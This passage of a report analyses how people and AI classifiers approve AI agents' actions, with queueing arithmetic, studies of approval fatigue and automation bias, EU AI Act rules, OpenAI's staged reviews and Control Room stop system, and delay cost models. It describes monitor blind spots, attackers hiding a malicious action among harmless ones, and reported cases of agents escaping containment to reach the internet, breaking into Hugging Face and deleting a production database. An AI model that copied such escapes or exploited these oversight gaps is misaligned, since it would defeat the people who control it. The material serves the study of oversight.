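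Extra signers would have helped very little, because everyone who looked at that page would have made the same mistake.

The signers lacked a second source of information. A device that the thieves hadn't compromised could have translated the code into plain words, such as "this hands control of the wallet to a new program". One person reading that translation would have been a better safeguard than ten people reading the page. A timelock on changes of control could also have helped, but only if somebody had used the delay to check the transaction on a different computer.

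## People approving AI actions: how much they catch

The people who signed the Bybit transfer at least knew it mattered. Someone who approves an AI agent's commands may get hundreds of requests a day, nearly all harmless, and has to notice the rare one that isn't. Whether she notices it depends partly on how much time she has for each request.

### How many requests a reviewer can handle

A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. A system of agents that asks for approval every ten seconds makes 360 requests an hour, so keeping up takes twelve reviewers working without a break. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the general condition that the number of requests multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time the reviewers have. Otherwise, requests pile up or reviewers spend less time on each.

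In practice twelve reviewers would be too few. Requests come in bursts, and some take much longer than two minutes. Reviewers who sit idle between bursts can't save that time for the next one, so a team needs spare capacity to clear a backlog, and these twelve have none. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait when requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them all:

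ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m.

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on the requests, m is the average time per request, and c² measures how much that time varies. If m is 2 minutes and c² is 1, the waits are as follows.

| Requests an hour | Share of time taken up | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
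| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 29.7 | 99% | 3.3 hours |

Increasing the load from 24 to 27 requests an hour more than doubles the wait. Larger teams cope better because a request can go to whoever is free. Under the same assumptions, a thirteenth reviewer would cut the average wait for the 360 requests to about 85 seconds, and a fourteenth would cut it to about 30. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares this wait with the time during which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the company has to add reviewers, send them fewer requests or block that kind of action.

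An agent that waits for each answer won't create a long queue, but it can work only as fast as the reviewer. Either way, the reviewer is under pressure to hurry. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when a queue builds up, it is rational for reviewers to check fewer AI outputs, and to check those less thoroughly, because time spent on one delays all the others. Similarly, when a promotion reduces the hours patent examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid, according to research that *Flow-by-Flow* cites.

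Sending a reviewer more requests could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An AI model scored each action's risk and sent the riskier ones to a reviewer, who made no mistakes on the first 25 and then became less reliable with each further request. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when she saw only the riskiest 64%. An attacker could also exploit her tiredness by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. This worked 40% of the time when the system sent her most of the routine actions, and never when it sent her about a quarter of them. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so the simulation can't show what share of actions is best to send to real people.

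### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest test on real people comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to need users' permission before running most commands. In auto mode, a separate AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and for every plan in later releases.

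Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

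Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using the classifier and a person together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. Presumably the commands that the classifier missed also tended to look less alarming to the testers.

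People also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, stopping about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the low rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many users evidently find the requests a nuisance. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

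Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

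Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably read a deletion command more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The 13.6% is best read as an estimate for people clicking through a stream of requests they have little stake in. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the live systems a business depends on.

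Even with a second approver, most dangerous commands would still get through. If two reviewers each catch 13.6% and judge independently, both miss a dangerous command 0.864 × 0.864, or about 75%, of the time, so together they catch about 25%. Matching the classifier would take about fifteen independent reviewers. The real figure for two is probably below 25%, because they read the same text, have both learned that requests are usually harmless, and may each rely on the other to look. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, they would catch about 21%. If both had already answered 50 requests and caught only 5% each, they would catch just under 10%, even judging independently.

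### Fatigue and automation bias

People approve bad actions for at least two reasons. One is approval fatigue, where they see so many requests that they stop reading them properly. Another is automation bias, where they may read carefully but trust the machine's suggestion over their own judgement. Showing people fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may do little about automation bias.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper warns against systems that learn what to allow from past approvals, because users who approve many requests may start doing so out of habit.

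*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same change over a longer period of seven months. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers asked for changes half as often. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

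Yu and colleagues think habit best explains this, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The typical time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They suspect the code spent most of that time in a queue, so the longer delay doesn't suggest more careful review.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a test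 of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI.

A better display may not help people judge AI agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere first watched twelve people supervise a web-browsing agent. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement, but the misplaced confidence is worrying. *Dependable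 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed faults that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular problem.

Approval requests often lack the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user saw a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does. The Bybit signers had much the same problem with their strings of code.

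Overseers may also lose skill over the years. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when she has to step in. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate pauses and having people keep doing some of the work themselves. These measures sound sensible, but the benefit of rotation is limited, because even people early in a session missed 83% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

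### Making people think before they approve

Some interfaces make people think by requiring them to give their own answer, or respond to a question, before accepting the AI's answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which forcing reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explaining the AI's advice did. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. But three versions of forcing also failed in a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

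Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on tasks closer to an agent's work. They gave 214 people an AI's plan for each of five writing tasks, with a draft based on it, and planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a second had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

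The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than none. Asking both questions didn't help further. Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so a company shouldn't choose safeguards by asking staff which ones they find useful.

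Forcing also takes reviewers' time. If reviewers had to answer a 30-second question for each of 360 requests an hour, three more reviewers would be needed. People would probably also learn to answer a repeated question without thinking, so it seems better to ask only about a few important actions.

### Approving a plan instead of each action

A reviewer could approve an agent's plan once and then let the agent carry out the steps. If each plan covers 60 actions, the 360 requests an hour become six plans, and a single reviewer has ten minutes for each.

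People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single permission requests. But this doesn't show that they catch more dangers, because a user may reject a plan just because she wants a different feature or a cheaper design. The higher rate probably reflects both such preferences and closer scrutiny, since plans are written in ordinary language, describe something the user cares about, and appear less often than permission requests.

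Plan approval is weak because the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do. At PocketOS, a plan for the routine task would probably not have mentioned deleting a storage volume, because the agent did that only after it had a login problem. Approving a plan therefore limits an agent only if something also stops it from going beyond the plan.

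*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested human involvement in both planning and execution, with agents that did everyday tasks. In most tasks, execution was most accurate when people took part in it step by step, since agents sometimes carried out good plans badly. People could improve poor plans, but their edits sometimes made good plans worse. Involvement at either stage did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent. So reviewing plans is a better use of a person's time than reviewing every command, but someone or something else still has to catch errors in execution.

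### Testing whether approval is real

A company can tell from its logs whether reviewers are doing more than clicking "approve". In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks classify each agent by how people actually supervise it. An agent counts as needing approval for every important action only if reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. If they approve by reflex, the bank must class the agent as one that handles whole tasks alone and asks for help only when it is unsure, regardless of its settings.

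Each of these signs can mislead. A request may stay open for ten minutes because the reviewer stepped away, and a very good agent would also have a low rejection rate. Only very short review times are strong evidence that the reviewer didn't check properly, since nobody can understand a long command in one second.

Planted errors are a better test because the company knows the right answer. It adds harmless but wrong actions to the stream of requests, makes sure they can't run, and counts how many the reviewers stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests using past cases. Experts judge these without time pressure, and the company compares the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. If reviewers do much worse, the company should reduce the load. The paper recommends capping approvals per reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed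 the cap.

The test needs more planted errors than a company might expect. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 scores 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The errors should also vary in difficulty. Someone who always stops a command to erase the whole disk may still approve a payment to a supplier whose name is wrong by one letter.

### Should an AI do the approving?

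An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can read every request within seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders the flagged actions. Across 10,000 real actions, the first check flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and only 0.4% were still blocked after the second. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action.

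The classifier still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

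Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that this kind of mistake is hard to avoid because only the user knows what she meant. No model can work out from "delete the old files" which ones she still needs. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate an AI reviewer in the same way. They also argue that none of the 21 products they surveyed left these decisions to an AI alone, but this is out of date because Claude Code now does so for most commands by default. It was never strong evidence, since companies can all adopt an approval button that users ignore.

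Vague requests are difficult for the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version with deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as a request to cancel old computing jobs when some of them belonged to other people. The classifier allowed most of the unsafe actions it checked. Agents also made some harmful changes by editing files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check at all. Ji and colleagues caution that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they chose the requests to be hard. They also didn't test how well people would have done.

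The agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they may miss the same dangers. Hiding the agent's explanations prevents it from persuading the classifier, but doesn't help if neither model detects that a command will also delete the backups. Anthropic's 89% figure is weak evidence on this, because Anthropic chose those commands to be clearly dangerous. The 52 real cases are more relevant, but Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

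Running the same reviewer repeatedly is a weak remedy. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), eight AI readings of faulty code together caught only 33 of 110 defects. As with human reviewers, the results depended heavily on what the AI was looking for. Telling it to look for whatever the existing tests didn't cover raised the total to 67, but false alarms on correct code rose from 16.0% to 36.7%.

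Outside tests of the classifier don't settle the question either. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so this is much stronger evidence about the agent than about the classifier. The software developer Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation of the result.

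Showing a reviewer what a command does may be more useful than adding another reviewer who reads the same text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested AI approvers on pairs of identical commands, where one used a dangerous tool and the other a harmless one. Approvers that read only the text blocked both alike. Approvers that predicted the effects reduced harm but not false refusals. A system that ran the command first and judged its effects reduced both, and blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. This method requires somewhere to run the command without lasting damage, which is feasible for file changes but not for a bank transfer.

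An AI reviewer looks clearly better than a person at approving a long stream of routine commands one by one. A person could then handle appeals when the AI blocks an action. At a false-refusal rate of 0.4%, 360 harmless requests an hour would produce only one or two wrongful blocks, and the person could spend twenty minutes or more on each. She might well know, for example, that the user did want the old files deleted. But she would never see the dangerous actions that the AI had approved. Catching those would need a separate check, such as having a person examine a few high-stakes actions whether or not the AI blocks them.

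## Rules and company practice for slowing AI actions

Few laws require anyone to slow an AI system down. As of December 2026, most of the friction on AI actions comes from rules that companies set for themselves and can drop when they like. There is very little public evidence on how well any of this friction works.

### Amazon's 90 days of "controlled friction"

Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in one week in early March 2026. In the worst of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon lost millions of orders to outages that month. According to internal documents, the outages happened because two-person approval was missing or bypassed, which let one engineer change a critical system alone.

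Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. The policy was to last 90 days and covered about 335 critical systems.

Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame for the outages. According to the Financial Times, a document prepared for a meeting about them first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to sign off their AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’*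 (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this too.

The denial is consistent with the 90-day policy, because the policy covers every change to a critical system, whether or not the engineer used AI. This is probably better than a rule limited to AI-written code. Such a rule would not have covered the one incident that Amazon accepts involved AI, because the engineer who trusted the wiki advice made the change herself. A second reviewer might also have missed the mistake if she had checked the change against the same wiki.

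The policy could have been worth its cost even with a small chance of preventing an outage. Suppose each of the 335 systems gets ten changes a week, and a second review takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Over 90 days, the reviews cost about $1.1 million. If an outage loses two million orders, each worth $5 in profit, the policy breaks even if it has an 11% chance of preventing one such outage. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of delaying useful changes, which could easily exceed the cost of the reviews.

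The 90 days ended in June, and Amazon does not appear to have published results. A fall in outages would prove little by itself, because four serious failures in a week is unusual and the following months would probably have been better even without the policy. Amazon could learn more by comparing the 335 systems with similar ones that the policy did not cover.

### Two people to confirm a match

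The European Union's AI Act contains one of the few legal requirements for more than one person to check an AI system's output. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by their faces or other physical traits, usually at a distance and without their participation. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

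Two people need not check a match in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception is large because it covers some of the most likely users of the technology. Their mistakes can also be among the most harmful, since a wrong match may lead to an arrest.

The two checkers' errors are likely to be correlated, because most wrong matches are people who look like someone on the list, and both checkers may be comparing the same blurred pictures.

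How much Article 14(5) helps therefore depends on what "separately" means in practice. Under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, one of the two people checking can be the system's operator, and the check should not cause unnecessary delay. If the operator confirms a match and then asks a colleague to agree, the colleague is doing what was called a primed check in the nurses' studies.

The rule does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed it along with most other duties for high-risk systems. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for the group that includes biometric identification, so Article 14(5) applies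 from 2 December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the original proposal, gives the same date as the latest these duties could start.

A system placed on the market before the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A private stadium that buys a system in 2027 and never substantially modifies it may therefore never have to follow the two-person rule, while a police force that buys the same system has until 2030, unless the exception covers it. This spares owners an expensive refit but also rewards them for buying early.

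A stricter rule already applies to police identifying people in public places in real time. The Act allows this only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and only where national law permits it. Police must also get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once, but they must ask for permission within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results, though this can't undo an arrest they have already made. This emergency route is still safer than New York's, where the governor can waive the wait for a bill and nobody checks the decision afterwards.

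Neither rule has much to do with AI agents. Article 14(5) covers biometric identification, so it doesn't require a second person to sign off before an agent deletes a company's database or pays the wrong supplier.

### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI set out its system of staged approval on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), describes the document in detail. A new model moves through three stages, and OpenAI has to review both the model and its safeguards before each move.

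| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, with no internet during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | OpenAI's own systems and the internet | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' systems | The model's own behaviour, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust training to make a model behave well. Research models have not finished their safety training. Researchers may also run them in much larger groups than customers do, and a training run involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that staff can find gaps in the isolation.

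The move to staff use is probably the most important step, and OpenAI calls it a major change in risk. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security limits, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves. Employees who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, must normally switch on Auto-Review, which picks out possibly dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. Employees therefore avoid the long stream of harmless requests that wore down the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

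Models undergo further tests before release, including tests by outside organisations for the most capable ones. OpenAI also re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during staff use. Staff use is therefore a kind of waiting period, with no fixed length, in which people actively look for faults. However, the model can already do serious damage inside the company during this period.

The strength of these reviews depends on who can block a release. OpenAI is revising its 2025 safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the current version, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The advisory group is not what Tsebelis calls a veto player, because the leaders can overrule it. The leaders also want to release models, so requiring their approval adds caution only when they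 believe there is a real problem. Outside testers can report a fault but can't stop a release.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, meaning full arguments from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and has so far published early guidelines.

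### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

Reviews between stages can't catch an agent that misbehaves in the middle of a stage. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI was working on a research question, supposedly without internet access. It found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The job should then have shut down automatically, but it ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. A month earlier, OpenAI had set a rule for its most serious alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within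 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule covered this alert, staff stopped the job about two hours late.

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, described in its *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each time a job requests more output, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission, and they refuse the request if it has been marked as stopped. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that the delay arises because the computers check a briefly stored copy of the permission instead of looking it up again for every request, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs, so they can't forget to include one.

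At the rate Knight Capital was losing money, a stop within 35 seconds would have limited its loss to about $6 million instead of more than $460 million. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. Control Room shortens only the time needed to carry out that decision, and it is unclear how much of September's two and a half hours was spent trying to do that and how much was spent deciding. If staff still took the full 30 minutes to judge an alert, a similar agent could run for about 45 minutes in all.

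A halt also can't recall a message the agent has already sent. Control Room works by refusing further output, so a program the agent has already started may keep running unless something else stops it.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all the research jobs it covers lose permission to run. For now, that includes every research job on OpenAI's most advanced models. An attacker therefore can't free a model by disabling the stop system, but a fault in that one system can halt a lot of harmless work. This is sensible for research, which can usually resume the next day, but would be dangerous for an AI system that helps run a power grid.

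Monitoring is expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Companies that run cheaper agents on low-risk work may not want to pay that much. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) reports that US lawmakers are pushing for AI "kill switches". A law that required only a switch would leave out the more expensive task of noticing in time that somebody should use it.

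### Pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped parts of its research three times in 2026. In July its agents got out of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then decided job by job which could restart.

In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. One reason was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company agreed to slow one of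 its own models for that reason.

The third pause followed the escape in September. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and added blocks at two independent layers of its network.

In each case staff used the time to look for faults and fix them, with mixed results. In September, about a month after OpenAI announced the August improvements, an agent still reached the internet. But the company had also extended its monitoring in August, and a monitor caught the agent within 15 minutes. No one can know how many other escapes the work prevented.

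All three pauses were voluntary, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reports. It said that a pause by one careful developer might leave the world less safe if others carried on. This is a serious argument against relying on voluntary pauses, but not against a pause that applies to everyone. It is also much weaker against short pauses to repair a known fault, since a company probably loses little of its lead in twelve days.

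### Requests that expire and payments that wait

Published designs for agent systems deal with smaller actions, such as a single purchase. Some treat an approval request as refused if nobody answers in time. This prevents an agent from treating silence as consent, and it stops people from approving a payment days later, when it no longer makes sense.

Software can already ask for permission through a person's phone, using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a 2021 standard from the OpenID Foundation. Each request has an expiry time, after which the program has no permission and must ask again. The same short message can appear on the phone and on the screen where the transaction began, so the person can check that they match. This might have helped the Bybit signers, but only if the message on the phone had described what the transaction really did. The standard was not written for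 AI agents, but the login company Auth0 offers it for them.

The time limit has to suit the reviewer's workload. The earlier reviewer needs an average of two minutes per request and receives 27 an hour at random times. If requests lapse after ten minutes in the queue, she never gets to about 11% of them. At 15 requests an hour, she would miss only about 2%. A busy company would refuse many good actions that nobody had reviewed, and an attacker could block an urgent repair by flooding the reviewer with other requests. A lapsed request could go to a second reviewer instead of being refused. This makes more sense for defensive actions, but somebody has to be on duty.

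Other proposals would add a cooling-off period before transactions between organisations clear. If one company's agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100 from another company's agent, someone at either company could notice before any money moves. These cooling-off periods appear to exist only as specifications, with no published results from real use.

Cooling-off periods between companies can also let either side escape a bad bargain without penalty, a problem that a hold inside a single company doesn't raise. Suppose the buyer's agent agrees to pay $10 a chair, and the price falls to $9 during a one-day wait. If the buyer can cancel for any reason, it will cancel and order again at the lower price. If the price rose instead, the seller would cancel and sell at the higher price. Agents could exploit this thousands of times a day. A workable rule would probably have to limit cancellation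 to mistakes and fraud, and somebody would have to decide which cancellations qualified.

Ordinary banking already has a narrower version. Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The rule would apply whether an agent or a person ordered the payment. Because it requires a specific suspicion, it doesn't delay most payments, but it also doesn't cover honest mistakes such as the 10,000 chairs.

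## Choosing which AI actions to slow, for how long and by whom

A bank deciding whether to hold a payment knows what kind of action it is judging. But a company's AI agent may edit a document, pay a supplier and delete customer records within the same minute, and a rule for delays that suits one of these actions could be wasteful or dangerous for another.

### One agent, three actions

Suppose an agent edits a shared file, pays a supplier $200,000, and permanently deletes customer records it has classified as outdated. As before, the reviewers approve 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. Each review takes ten minutes and costs $10. All these inputs are invented.

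| | File edit | Large payment | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are bad | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from a bad action | $100 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Benefit of a good action | $20 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Detection rate per hour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of waiting per hour | $2 | $20 | $4 |
| **Loss a second signer prevents** | $0.32 | $320 | $3,200 |
| **Cost of a second signer** | $11 | $98 | $53 |
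| **Best wait with no signers** | None | 7.8 hours | 62 hours |

The second signer's costs are her time and the good actions she refuses. Both figures are averages over all the actions the agent proposes.

The file edit should go ahead at once. The payment justifies either a second signer or a wait, and a 7.8-hour wait cuts its expected cost from $2,000 to about $200. Two signatures alone are not enough for the deletion, because they would leave an average loss of $800, which is more than a good deletion is worth.

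Signatures also shorten the best wait, because fewer bad actions are left to catch. With two signatures, the best wait falls to 32 hours for the deletion and to under two hours for the payment. Using both signatures and a wait on the deletion costs about $250 on average, compared with $290 for the long wait alone. The saving is small, but the signatures also protect the company if nobody looks at the request during the wait.

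### Making the deletion reversible

The losses in the table depend mostly on whether someone can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action completely: somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the person restoring it must already have permission to do so, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Even a file edit can fail to meet these conditions. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they erased whatever a colleague had written since. Merging the versions worked if the colleague had changed a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

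Delaying an action so that it can be undone is often better than reviewing it beforehand. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway, which hosted the database, already gave people who deleted data through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent used a route that deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data from its own backups, as its employee Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and now applies the 48-hour delay to every route.

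In the example, the company could hide the customer records immediately and erase them later. Hiding them would provide most of the benefit, so waiting to erase them might cost 40 cents an hour instead of $4. The best wait would then be 85 hours, and the expected cost would fall from $290 to about $38. Hiding the records could also raise the detection rate, because staff who need a record will notice it is missing.

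Sorting actions by whether they can be undone is hard. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a Microsoft system for supervising agents, labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible, and an AI model judges the "maybe" cases. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, but when Sufi later reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 of the ratings matched. Turan had an AI model judge 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. It labelled 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. A company could keep a short, fixed list of actions that are always delayed, including permanent deletion, and leave the borderline cases to judgement.

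### Inattentive reviewers and faster agents

Suppose the people who should be checking pending actions are busy, and the detection rate falls to a tenth of what it was.

| | Best wait | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, attentive reviewers | 7.8 hours | $200 |
| Payment, inattentive reviewers | 32 hours | $1,040 |
| Deletion, attentive reviewers | 62 hours | $290 |
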